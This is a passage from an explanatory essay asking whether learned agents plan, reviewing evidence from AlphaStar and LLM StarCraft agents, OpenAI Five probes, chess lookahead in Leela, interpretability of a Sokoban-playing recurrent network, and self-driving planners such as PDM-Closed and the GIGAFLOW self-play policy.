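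One experiment varied the network's memory. The network with no memory won 84 percent of its games against the very_hard bot, although one would expect it to do badly if a player needs to carry a plan through the game. The network with an LSTM, the kind of memory AlphaStar had in 2019, won 70 percent. A third network used a transformer, which can draw directly on earlier steps. It won 85 percent after the same amount of training and 89 percent after twice as much, while the memoryless network stopped improving.

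The LSTM network predicted human actions better than the memoryless one but played worse. This surprised Mathieu and colleagues, who could train only once with each setting, so the exact gap may not be reliable. Still, an agent that retains nothing from one step to the next can evidently beat this opponent most of the time.

Part of the explanation may be that the game stores much of what a player needs to remember. For example, the memoryless network can see a half-built factory, which shows what the player was preparing. Its input also includes its own previous action and the last known state of enemy buildings. With this information, it can continue a strategy without keeping a plan in memory.

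This doesn't show that the 2019 agent used its memory so little. Behaviour cloning never rewards winning, and months of league play might have taught the LSTM to hold information that it didn't learn to hold through imitation. The very_hard bot is also a weaker opponent than a Grandmaster. And planning does not always need memory, because a network could in principle work out a new plan at every step. But the result removes one reason for thinking that AlphaStar must have carried a plan through the game, namely that its play could not otherwise have stayed coherent for ten minutes.

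Mathieu and colleagues also built an agent that does search. They adapted MuZero, a DeepMind method in which a program learns a world model. An encoder turns the current observation into a list of numbers, h0. The model calculates h1 = L(h0, a), its prediction of the next internal state if the agent takes action a, and can repeat the calculation to look further ahead. Other parts of the network use each h to calculate a probability for each action and an estimated result. Monte Carlo tree search uses these predictions to compare a small sample of actions drawn from the policy. The search chooses only the type of action and the wait before the next one, while the imitation policy fills in details such as the target.

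This agent meets both of Carlsmith's conditions for planning. Searching during play helped at every stage of training. In the final comparison, search raised the agent's Elo rating from 1,425 to 1,578, a lead that corresponds to winning about seven games in ten.

The researchers then tried to use search during training, as AlphaGo Zero does, by teaching the policy to imitate the search's choices. In these preliminary experiments the policy quickly collapsed to a few actions whose value it greatly overestimated. To find the cause, they trained a new policy on actions that search had chosen. This policy played worse with search than without it. They think the search proposes actions that rarely appear in the human games, and that the value estimates for such actions are too high. AlphaGo Zero could correct such errors by playing more games under known rules, but these agents could learn only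 from a fixed set of recordings.

In the final comparison, "robustness" measures how well an agent does against the reference opponent it does worst against. "Actor-critic" agents learn from wins and losses using a value function, and fine-tuned agents had extra training on games that very strong players won. The plain behaviour cloning agent scores 88 percent here rather than 84 because the researchers made its choices less random.

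| Agent | Search during play | Robustness | Elo | Wins against very_hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero Supervised with search | Yes | 50% | 1578 | 95% |
| Emphatic Offline Actor-Critic | No | 43% | 1563 | 97% |
| Offline Actor-Critic | No | 43% | 1548 | 98% |
| Fine-tuned Behaviour Cloning | No | 36% | 1485 | 95% |
| MuZero Supervised | No | 30% | 1425 | 92% |
| Behaviour Cloning | No | 25% | 1380 | 88% |
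| very_hard built-in bot | – | 3% | 1000 | 50% |
| AlphaStar Supervised, one network for all races | No | 8% | 1171 | 75% |
| AlphaStar Supervised, one network per race | No | 17% | 1280 | 82% |
| AlphaStar Supervised, one network per race, fine-tuned | No | 44% | 1545 | 94% |
| AlphaStar Final | No | 100% | 2968 | 100% |

The agent that searches ranks first among the new agents, but only 15 points ahead of an actor-critic agent that doesn't search. AlphaStar Final, which doesn't search either, is almost 1,400 points ahead of both. It had a separate network for each race and used several orders of magnitude more computing power to practise against live opponents, so the comparison isn't a fair test of search. But the table does show that an agent can plan explicitly at StarCraft and still be far weaker than one that doesn't search.

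Lookahead search might have made AlphaStar Final stronger too, but nobody in this study added it. AlphaStar Final's network may already do some lookahead internally. We can't tell whether it does from the fact that search helped the weaker agents, because explicit search can improve on whatever a network computes in a single pass.

On this evidence, habit seems to explain AlphaStar's play better than planning does. DeepMind gave it no planner, league training could plausibly have produced its good strategies, and some of its mistakes look like useful actions repeated where they serve no purpose. This judgement is based on evidence from outside the network, because the 2019 paper reports ratings, replays and the effect of removing parts of the system, but no probes of the network for future events and no interventions on what it represents. Carlsmith was right to treat the question as open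 in 2021. AlphaStar may have planned latently, but its behavior can be explained without assuming that it did.

### Agents that write plans or predict the game

Since 2025, many StarCraft researchers have turned to language models, which receive a written description of the game and reply with actions. These agents often do have an explicit planning component. They usually play against one of the game's built-in programs, at up to level 7 ("VeryHard"). That level appears to be the very_hard bot that AlphaStar Final beat every time.

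*Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5, a fairly old OpenAI model, won 75 percent of its games against the VeryHard program when given expert instructions. In *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025), a language model acts as strategic planner for several agents trained by imitation. Against the level 7 opponent, the system won 18 games out of 20 with GPT-4o as the planner and 3 with the much smaller Qwen-3 8B, so its performance depends heavily on which model does the planning. The planner might be predicting what each strategy would lead to, or recalling good advice about StarCraft from its training text.

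*Orak* (2025), a benchmark of video games for language models, credits GPT-4o with "remarkable planning abilities" on the basis of its performance, which is the kind of inference Carlsmith warned about. Most of the proprietary models tested won more than half of their StarCraft matches, but each played at most four, and the game was paused while they generated their moves. AlphaStar played much better with no planning component, so a few wins can't establish that GPT-4o plans.

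A more informative experiment adds a world model to an agent and measures the difference it makes. In *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on about 50,000 examples to predict what a player would see five seconds after a proposed series of actions. In their agent, one model suggests an action, the world model predicts the result, and the first model keeps or changes its suggestion. In one case the agent proposed building a supply depot. The world model predicted that this would leave only 50 minerals while the player still had plenty of room for more units, so the agent trained a worker instead.

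With a 32-billion-parameter model making the decisions, the agent won 50 percent of its games at level 5, 40 percent at level 6 and 50 percent at level 7. Without the predictions, the same model won 20, 25 and 20 percent. Each percentage comes from 20 games, so the totals are 28 wins out of 60 with the predictions and 13 out of 60 without them, a difference that is unlikely to be luck.

Some of the gain may come from reconsidering the action rather than from foresight. Zhang and colleagues checked this at level 7 with a smaller model, which won none of its 20 games unaided. It won one game when it reconsidered without a prediction, two with predictions from an untrained model, and four with predictions from the trained world model. The wins increased in the expected order, but there were too few to separate the contributions with confidence. Reconsidering alone also prevented most of the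 agent's problems with running out of supply.

The world model forecast the player's own economy well but the enemy poorly. Its predictions of where enemy forces would be were slightly worse than assuming that nothing would change. AlphaStar's designers had avoided the problem of an imperfect model by not using one. The agent was also slow. Its smaller version took nearly 12 seconds to make each decision, with the game paused, while AlphaStar had to act several times a second.

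*JEV-Star* (2026) tries to avoid the delay by splitting the work between two models. A fast model called JEV picks actions, with a median response time of 0.422 seconds, and GPT-6 gives longer-term guidance, such as saving resources for a later purchase or keeping the army on one objective. The system beat the level 7 program in four full games, at an estimated cost of $3.71 each. On a separate set of 35 battle maps, it destroyed 37.69 percent of the enemy on average, compared with 16.50 percent for an earlier controller that used JEV alone. Other changes to the controller may account for part of that improvement, and four wins are too few to show how often the system would win.

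*LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026), which adds a working memory to a language model, also tests against built-in opponents, at levels 5 and 6. Beating these programs is much easier than reaching Grandmaster, and a network that copies human actions and has no memory can beat the level 7 program in more than four games out of five. But that network learned from over a million StarCraft games, and each agent in the early AlphaStar league played the equivalent of up to 200 years. In Zhang and colleagues' agent, the language model that makes the decisions had no special training in StarCraft, and only the world model learned from recorded games. Planning may help most when a player has had so little practice.

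## What has been found inside other game-playing networks?

At least one network trained by model-free reinforcement learning does plan, and researchers can describe fairly precisely how. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. There is also good evidence that a chess network looks a few moves ahead without running a search. The evidence is weaker for Dota 2, which is much more like StarCraft than Sokoban or chess is. All of this evidence comes from examining the networks' activations.

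### Forecasts in Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five characters fight to destroy each other's base, in games that last about 40 minutes on average. OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions OG in April 2019, used one LSTM for each of its five characters. It learned through model-free reinforcement learning, playing against current and past versions of itself. Like AlphaStar, it did not use search and had no separate level of decision-making for strategy.

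Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked for plans in the hidden state, the numbers that an LSTM carries from one step to the next. They reasoned that little else in the system could keep a character's actions consistent over a long stretch of play. They trained probes with several layers, called decoders. These are small networks that estimate from the hidden state how soon some event will happen, such as the team destroying a tower.

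The decoders are trained on labels that encode how far off each event is. Let x_t be 1 if the event happens at the next step and 0 otherwise. The label is y_t = max(γ·y_{t+1}, x_t), with γ = 1 − 1/900, so it is 1 just before the event and is multiplied by γ for each step further back. A step lasts about 0.13 seconds, so the label is about 0.78 half a minute before a tower falls and about 0.47 a minute and a half before. If no tower is going to fall, the label stays near 0.

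OpenAI Five trained on 34-second pieces of games, and many events happened after a piece ended. Raiman and colleagues therefore used the decoder's own prediction at the end of each piece in place of the missing label, and discounted backwards from there. Value functions learn in much the same way, by using later estimates to correct earlier ones.

In tests on 1,000 games of self-play, the decoders could often predict an objective well before it happened. Raiman and colleagues describe this as evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. The predictions generally improved as OpenAI Five trained for longer. In one game against OG, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later OpenAI Five was about to attack them. In the other game, the decoders stopped predicting an attack on a tower when an enemy character came to defend it.

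But someone watching the game might have made the same predictions. For example, five characters walking towards a poorly defended tower will probably attack it within a minute. Raiman and colleagues report no comparison with decoders trained on the visible state of the game, and no interventions, such as editing the hidden state to see whether the team attacks a different tower.

The decoders could also predict when the enemy would destroy one of the team's buildings. OpenAI Five doesn't choose the enemy's actions, so that information is a forecast, not a plan. The information in the hidden state about the team's own attacks could be a forecast too. Even a player acting from habit would benefit from knowing that a fight is coming, because the best next action often depends on it. These results show that the hidden state contains information about the next minute or so, but they don't show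 that the network compares different things it could do in that time.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaGo Zero does in Go. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search. The network has 15 layers and reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess using a single forward pass per move. It learned by imitating the results of searches that an earlier version ran, so its training was not model-free. But during the tests, any lookahead had to happen inside the network.

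To find positions that require looking ahead, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved but a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only if White has already seen the rook move, which is the third move counting both players' turns.

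Leela's network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test whether those for h4 affect the choice of the knight move. They used a causal intervention called activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece moved, where the first move was no longer correct. They then copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If this makes the correct move much less likely, the network was using information in that square's activations.

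Patching the square where the third move lands in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. For comparison, the researchers looked at the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands. Patching that square reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50 percent to 37 percent.

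"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" also reports part of the route that information about later moves takes through the chess network Leela. A transformer's attention heads move information between positions, which in Leela are the squares of the board. One head in layer 12 often moves information from the landing square of the solution's third move to the landing square of its first. Setting that one connection to zero reduced the log odds of the correct first move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

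Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece. Some, for example, connect a square to those a knight could reach from it. Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece that would make the third move and blocked their connections from the square where it would land. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles they tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to work out what the piece could do from that square, which is close to Carlsmith's condition (a), using a model of what actions lead to. A probe could also predict where the third move would land with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a network with random weights.

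Garfinkel had expected lookahead in a feedforward network to take far more than eight layers. Leela's network has 15 layers and appears to look at least two moves beyond the current one. But Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares that line with others, so their results are little evidence of whether it meets condition (b), choosing the actions with better outcomes.

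*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined longer sequences and alternative lines. Probes detected information about the fifth and seventh moves, although the signal for the seventh was weak and that move seems to be near the network's limit. To study the alternatives, Cruz used 609 puzzles, including positions where the network rated two first moves about equally. Disrupting the square where the third move of one line lands often made the network more likely to start the other line, which is how a player comparing where the two lines lead would respond.

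Cruz still could not tell whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The head in layer 12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, and its role depends on whether the opponent captures the first piece where it lands. This suggests that the network has learned a collection of tactical patterns. But the same patterns seem to work whether they begin on the first, third or fifth move, so the network is combining them into longer lines and not just recognising whole positions. It is hard to say where such pattern matching stops and planning begins. For Carlsmith's purposes, it matters more how often the network looks ahead, which is uncertain because the puzzles favour looking ahead.

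A network can also look ahead and then play something else. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies Jenner and colleagues' tests to what it calls "forgotten" puzzles, to find out whether lookahead had failed or been overridden. It concludes that learned priors, roughly habits about which moves are usually good, can override lookahead. If so, mistakes such as AlphaStar trapping its own army are even weaker evidence against planning than they seemed, because a network might work out a good plan and still act from habit.

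### Thinking time in Sokoban

In the usual research version of Sokoban, an agent moves around an eight-by-eight grid with walls and has to push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and one careless push may make the level impossible. Researchers often use Sokoban to test planning for this reason.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 900,000 computer-generated levels by model-free reinforcement learning. The network's memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Each update combines a square's numbers with those of its neighbours. The network has three layers of this kind of memory, runs through them three times before each move, and carries the results over to the next move.

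The recurrent network solved 99 percent of the ordinary test levels. An agent with an explicit world model, which simulated possible futures before acting, solved 84 percent under the same training setup. A large feedforward network solved 96 percent, so these figures alone would not show that the recurrent network plans. Guez and colleagues also trained a small network and erased its memory at every step, and it still solved around 95 percent of the easy levels.

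Guez and colleagues therefore tried giving the network more time. They kept its weights fixed and made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, and it solved about 5 percent more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simple LSTM did not improve. This is the sign of planning that Garfinkel looked for. Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by such behaviour rather than by its mechanism, and asked whether a definition should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. But the extra time might have helped in some other way, so other researchers examined what the network does with it.

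In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same design and noticed that the agent sometimes walked in circles before touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. When they made the agent wait six steps first, about three quarters of these early circles disappeared. They also trained versions that could stand still with a smaller penalty than for walking. These versions replaced much of their circling with standing still, and the total time spent on the two stayed about the same. The agent appears to have learned to delay its first pushes until the network had done more computation.

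### Finding the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. To look for plans, they trained probes on the activations for a single square. Some probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. Others predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square.

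Both kinds of probe did far better than probes trained on the board itself, a comparison the Dota 2 study did not make. When each prediction is drawn as an arrow on its square, the arrows usually form paths from boxes to targets. These paths change as the network runs. In one level, the network first formed an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, the predictions got more accurate as it waited. During training, the network began to benefit from waiting at about the same time as these representations appeared.

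Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. To redirect it, they added the pattern for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the third layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8 percent of attempts, compared with 27.8 percent for random patterns of similar size. When they changed the route planned for a box, the figures were 80.6 percent and 4.1 percent. The activations therefore help determine the agent's route as well as predict it.

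Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study used difficult standard levels instead of simple ones made for the purpose. Probes could predict more than 90 percent of box moves 50 steps in advance. Editing the activations changed the direction of a box as intended about half the time. The success rate rose to 82.5 percent when the researchers tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any of them worked without getting the box stuck. If they imposed a bad plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually formed and followed a better one. A player following a fixed habit wouldn't be expected to recover this way.

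Bush and colleagues also give examples of the network forming plans in levels unlike those it trained on, including some with extra boxes and some in which walls appear and disappear. This is similar to closing the delivery robot's bridge. But these are only examples, so we can't tell from them how reliably the network succeeds.

### How the network builds and revises a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. The memory consists of 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. They found that 59 of these channels store the plan. In a channel for pushing boxes to the right, for example, a high number on a square means a box there will go right.

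Suppose a box has to go two squares down and two squares right to reach its target. The network starts the plan from both ends, raising the numbers in the relevant channels next to the box and next to the target. It then extends the two pieces towards each other using kernels, small grids of weights that pass a high number on to the neighbouring square. For a rightward path, one kernel extends it forwards from the box and another extends it backwards from the target. Other kernels connect channels for different directions, which allows a path to turn. These kernels are weaker, so the network tends to extend a path in a straight line until something blocks the way.

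These kernels encode that a box pushed right moves one square right. They are part of a world model that the network learned even though its training was model-free. Walls and other obstacles add negative numbers, which stop a path from running through those squares.

The same kernels let the network revise a plan. If a path runs into an obstacle, the negative number at its end spreads back along it and erases the last few steps. Another path can then grow from the point where the bad one began. Programmers call this backtracking in ordinary search algorithms.

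Often more than one path is possible. The box in the example can go down and then right, or right and then down, and both paths appear in the activations at first. But at each square, the channels for different directions suppress one another, so the path with the slightly higher activation grows stronger and the other fades. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections that cause this suppression, both paths stayed active. In the intact network, a separate group of channels extracts the next action from the remaining path.

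When two boxes need to cross the same square at different times and in different directions, the network stores the later push in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term channel after the earlier push is finished. So the stored plan includes more than what the agent is about to do next.

To test whether the network needs these stored plans, Taufeeque and colleagues cleared the memory of all 59 plan channels at every step, so that their values depended only on the latest observation. This reduced the rate at which the network solved levels by 57.6 percent. Clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, and clearing 37 plan channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3 percent.

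The researchers also used what they had learned to improve the network, which had trained only on ten-by-ten boards, counting the outer walls. When they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, it solved a forty-by-forty level. They found the same kinds of kernels and the same competition between paths in four other networks that they trained separately.

### Is this planning?

The network clearly meets Carlsmith's condition (a), since it uses a partial model of what pushes do to work out where they would lead. Whether it meets condition (b) is less clear. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for activations that represent the value of each plan and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans, predicting how well each would turn out and choosing the best. Bush and colleagues, however, wrote that the process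 resembles a search that runs forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

The 2025 study explains much of this disagreement. Competing paths do coexist, at least briefly, and the strength of their activations determines which one prevails. The activations are somewhat like a value estimate, because targets strengthen a path and obstacles weaken it. But they don't record a path's length, even though the agent loses reward with every step. The network tends to choose the shorter path because it usually connects the box to the target first.

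The network selects pushes because of where they lead, although it does not score each complete plan as a textbook search would. It rejects a blocked route because of an obstacle several moves away, and it can represent that obstacle's effect before the box has moved. This seems easily close enough to planning for Carlsmith's purposes. If the network plans, we would expect it to use extra time, abandon a blocked route and follow an edited plan, and it has done all three. The remaining disagreement is about whether to call the process a search.

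People who thought that playing Sokoban well takes planning were therefore right about this network, although its score on ordinary levels did not establish that it plans. Taufeeque and colleagues also present the network as a "mesa-optimizer", a system that has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning. That supports Carlsmith's suggestion that training can produce a planner that nobody designed.

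### What this means for AlphaStar

DeepMind gave AlphaStar no planner, which was one reason to think it acts from habit. That reason is weaker now, because the Sokoban network wasn't given a planner either. But planning is unusually useful in Sokoban. The agent can see the whole board, it has no opponent, and a push always has the same result. Each level has a new layout, so a memorised solution is little use, and one wrong push can lose the level. In StarCraft, a few well-practised openings can win many games.

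The Sokoban network's design also helps. A path grows by repeating one simple operation, and a recurrent network can apply the same weights repeatedly while keeping the unfinished path in memory. The Sokoban network's memory is laid out like the board, so adjacent squares are adjacent positions in memory. AlphaStar's LSTM has no such layout. When Guez and colleagues replaced the map-like memory with ordinary LSTMs, the network solved only 74 percent of the Sokoban levels.

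These advantages may not be essential. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a feedforward network that plays Sokoban and in a recurrent network that plays a simplified Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

The same tests would be harder to run on AlphaStar. A Sokoban plan has an obvious form, a direction for each box on each square, and the network has only 1.29 million parameters. Chess puzzles come with the best line of play already worked out. For StarCraft, researchers would first have to guess how the network might represent something like an air attack three minutes away. They would then have to show that the network's activations predict the attack better than the visible game does, and edit those activations to see whether AlphaStar starts building a different army.

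## Do self-driving cars plan, and how much do they understand of what is going on?

Many self-driving cars plan because engineers built a planner into them. The planner predicts where other road users will go, simulates several paths the car could take, and picks the one with the best result. Newer systems leave more of these decisions to neural networks, which makes it harder to tell whether they plan. How much a car understands about a scene is a separate question, and its mistakes are often better evidence of its understanding than its successes.

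Carlsmith counted various self-driving cars as planners. He wrote in a footnote that their route planning "relies on a fairly impoverished model of the world", but admitted, "I haven't investigated this."

### From the route to the next few seconds

A self-driving car searches a map of connected lanes for a route to its destination. On the road, it predicts where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. It chooses its own path and speed for that time, and keeps revising both as the traffic changes.

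A modular system gives these jobs to separate components. *Spatial Intelligence of a Self-driving Car and Rule-Based Decision Making* (2023) describes a system in which one component selects a sequence of lanes, another constructs a manoeuvre, and a third finds the shape of the path by heuristic search. A fourth sets the speed, using a graph of position against time on which the predicted movement of another car rules out certain positions at certain moments. When the car does something undesirable, engineers can often tell which rule failed.

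Engineers in this field use the word "planner" for almost any component that outputs a path, even one that never considers an alternative. So a system with a "planner" doesn't necessarily plan in Carlsmith's sense.

### A left turn across traffic

Suppose a car has to turn left across the oncoming lane without a green arrow, which engineers call an unprotected left turn. Another car is approaching at 15 metres a second and is 45 metres from the point where their paths cross, so it will get there in three seconds.

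A modular system might consider three options. If the car keeps its speed, it will be in the oncoming lane between the second and fourth seconds, so the system predicts a crash with an oncoming car. If it speeds up, it will clear the lane after 2.8 seconds, just before the other car arrives. If it slows down, it will enter the lane after four seconds, after the other car has passed. The system gives the first option a score of zero and the second a low score, so the car slows down. A moment later the system repeats the calculation. If the other driver has begun braking to let the car through, turning at once may now score best.

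*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner of this kind, called PDM-Closed. It combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane to make 15 candidate paths. It predicts that every other road user will keep the same speed and direction, simulates its own movement along each path for four seconds, and scores the results on progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. It then follows the path with the highest score. If it predicts a crash within two seconds even on that path, it brakes hard instead.

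This clearly meets both of Carlsmith's conditions for planning, but the model behind the predictions is very narrow. It contains lanes, positions and speeds, but nothing about why another driver might brake, and in it other drivers don't react to what the car does. In some more elaborate planners, the forecast depends on the car's own path, so it can include an oncoming driver slowing down because the car has edged forward.

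An end-to-end network takes in sensor data, such as camera images, and outputs a path without using such a list of options. The path is often a series of points that the car should reach at set times. At the same junction, the network receives images of the oncoming car and outputs points that either bend across the lane or stop short of it. If engineers trained the network on recordings of human drivers, the points show roughly where a human driver would have gone.

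A network can produce a path in this way without planning, just as GPT-3 can write a business plan without comparing the results of different strategies. The network might still compare possible turns in its activations, as the Sokoban network compares routes for its boxes. To find out, researchers would have to look inside the network for a turn it rejected and test whether changing the predicted outcome of that turn changes the path.

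A network can also learn good decisions from another network. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a "teacher" that receives exact information about the traffic first learns to drive through reinforcement learning. A "student" that receives only images then learns to copy what the teacher would do in the situations that the student's own driving leads to. In one comparison, reinforcement learning directly from images needed roughly 3,000 times as many steps as copying to reach the same driving score. The student may wait for the oncoming car without having learned from a crash what happens if it doesn't.

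### Rules and learned planners in nuPlan

Dauner and colleagues tested several planners in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each test starts from a real traffic situation and lasts 15 seconds. The planners received detailed maps and the exact positions of other road users, so the test measured how they chose a path, not how well they detected their surroundings.

One of the planners was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule that is more than twenty years old. After a graph search picks the lanes, the rule sets the car's acceleration:

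dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

In this formula, v is the current speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the car in front, s\* the gap the designers consider safe, and a the maximum acceleration. The exponent δ controls how quickly the acceleration falls off as the car nears its target speed. If a = 1 metre per second squared, v = 12 and v₀ = 15 metres per second, s\* = 10 metres and δ = 4, then with a 20-metre gap the car accelerates at 1 − 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.34 metres per second squared. With a 10-metre gap, it brakes at 0.41 metres per second squared. Apart from the choice of lanes, this is a fixed reaction to the car's speed and the gap ahead.

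The rule drove better than the learned planners in the study. PDM-Closed, which adds forecasts and a comparison of candidates to the same rule, did much better still. All scores in the table run from 0 to 100. The first measures driving in traffic that reacts to the car, and the second measures driving in traffic that replays the recording. The third measures how closely the planner's output matches the human driver's path over eight seconds.

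| Planner | Driving, reactive traffic | Driving, replayed traffic | Match with human path |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rule, forecasts and 15 candidates) | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| PDM-Hybrid (PDM-Closed with a learned correction) | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| IDM (rule only) | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| PDM-Open (learned, cannot see other traffic) | 54 | 50 | 86 |
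| Urban Driver (learned) | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 80 | 94 | 100 |

PDM-Closed scores about 15 points higher than IDM, which is a fairly direct measure of what planning adds. When Dauner and colleagues removed its forecasts of other traffic, its score with reactive traffic fell from 92 to 86. But some of the gain may be specific to the test, because PDM-Closed scores its candidate plans with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's own. It also can't change lanes, and the tests did not check how it copes with unfamiliar towns or new kinds of situation.

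The last column shows why matching a human's path is a poor measure of driving. The best match came from PDM-Open, a small network that receives the centre line of the lane and the car's own recent movement, but no information about other vehicles. It can still predict a person's path well because, over eight seconds, that path mostly follows the lane. When the network drives the car, each small error puts the car in a slightly different position, where the network makes another error. In one example, the car eventually leaves the road.

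PDM-Hybrid uses a network to correct only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead. The planner replaces that part before the simulated car steers by it, so the car drives exactly as before, yet its score for matching the human path doubles from 42 to 84. Similarly, in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, a StarCraft agent whose network was better at predicting human actions played worse.

This result counted against the common belief that rules generalise badly and learned planners do better. It did not show that learned planners have to be worse, because those in the study had mostly learned to copy people.

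### Learning to drive without people

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used no human driving data in training. In this Apple study, a single network controlled all the cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians in a simulator called GIGAFLOW, with up to 150 of them sharing a map. They received rewards for reaching their goals and driving properly in their lanes, and penalties for faults such as collisions and running red lights. The researchers varied the weight of each reward, so some drivers were cautious and others were likely to run red lights. No driver could see another's goals or weights. The full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or some 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

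The resulting policy has only six million parameters and no search or planning module. It chooses each action in one forward pass of a feedforward network, yet it beat specialised systems on three driving benchmarks, including Dauner and colleagues' planner on nuPlan. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, and the researchers attributed all of them to faults in the simulation or to other road users. On another benchmark, based on recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers judged that in five of these the policy was at fault and could have avoided the crash.

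In a longer test in its own simulator, the policy drove on average more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years, between incidents. For reference, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police. The comparison doesn't show that the policy is safer than a person, because the researchers reduced the random disturbances in the simulator and set every driver to prioritise safety. They also gave the policy the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, whereas a real car would have to work them out from its sensors. They acknowledge that all of the work was done in simulation.

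The paper claims that the policy exhibits "long-horizon planning without any dedicated planning or search modules", although it also calls the policy "reactive". The main evidence is a test in which the policy had to reach a goal about 20 seconds away. It took the direct route when the road was clear and a different one when the researchers placed an obstruction 156 metres ahead. PDM-Closed, an explicit planner, compares paths only four seconds ahead, which is 60 metres at 15 metres a second, so the network responded without search to something further away than PDM-Closed would consider at that speed.

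The policy also changed its manoeuvres to suit the traffic and the vehicle. At an unprotected left turn, it waited if the oncoming car kept going and turned if that car yielded. It squeezed past an obstacle in a narrow vehicle, made a U-turn in a compact one, and made a three-point turn in a larger one.

A planner would do all this, but a learned habit could produce the same behavior. The researchers varied vehicle sizes throughout training and saw drivers reroute around accidents and obstructions during it. The policy could have learned to take the side street when the road ahead is blocked, like the delivery robot whose trainers closed the bridge one day in ten. The researchers also measured how much removing each nearby vehicle changed the policy's actions, but this shows which vehicles matter, not whether the network compares alternatives. The evidence in the paper shows that the policy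 makes good long-range decisions but leaves open whether it plans.

Later studies suggest that the policy's success depended a good deal on the details of its training. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) built on the same ideas and trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. In tests designed to check these skills, the policies almost always turned from the correct lane and got through intersections without collisions. But they did worse than the original policy on the benchmarks, partly because they ignored stop signs and relied too much on other cars to cooperate.

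A policy trained only among copies of itself can understandably struggle with other kinds of drivers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) found that a policy with a simple reward almost never caused a collision with traffic like itself, but did worse among cars that follow the IDM rule, even after 100 billion steps of training. According to the paper, the variety of driving styles in GIGAFLOW largely solves this problem. Human drivers may still be harder to deal with, and *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained by self-play may behave unpredictably and be unable to coordinate safely with people. AlphaStar may have had a similar weakness against strategies that its league never discovered, but neither system's weakness shows whether it plans.

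### Waymo's cars in 2026

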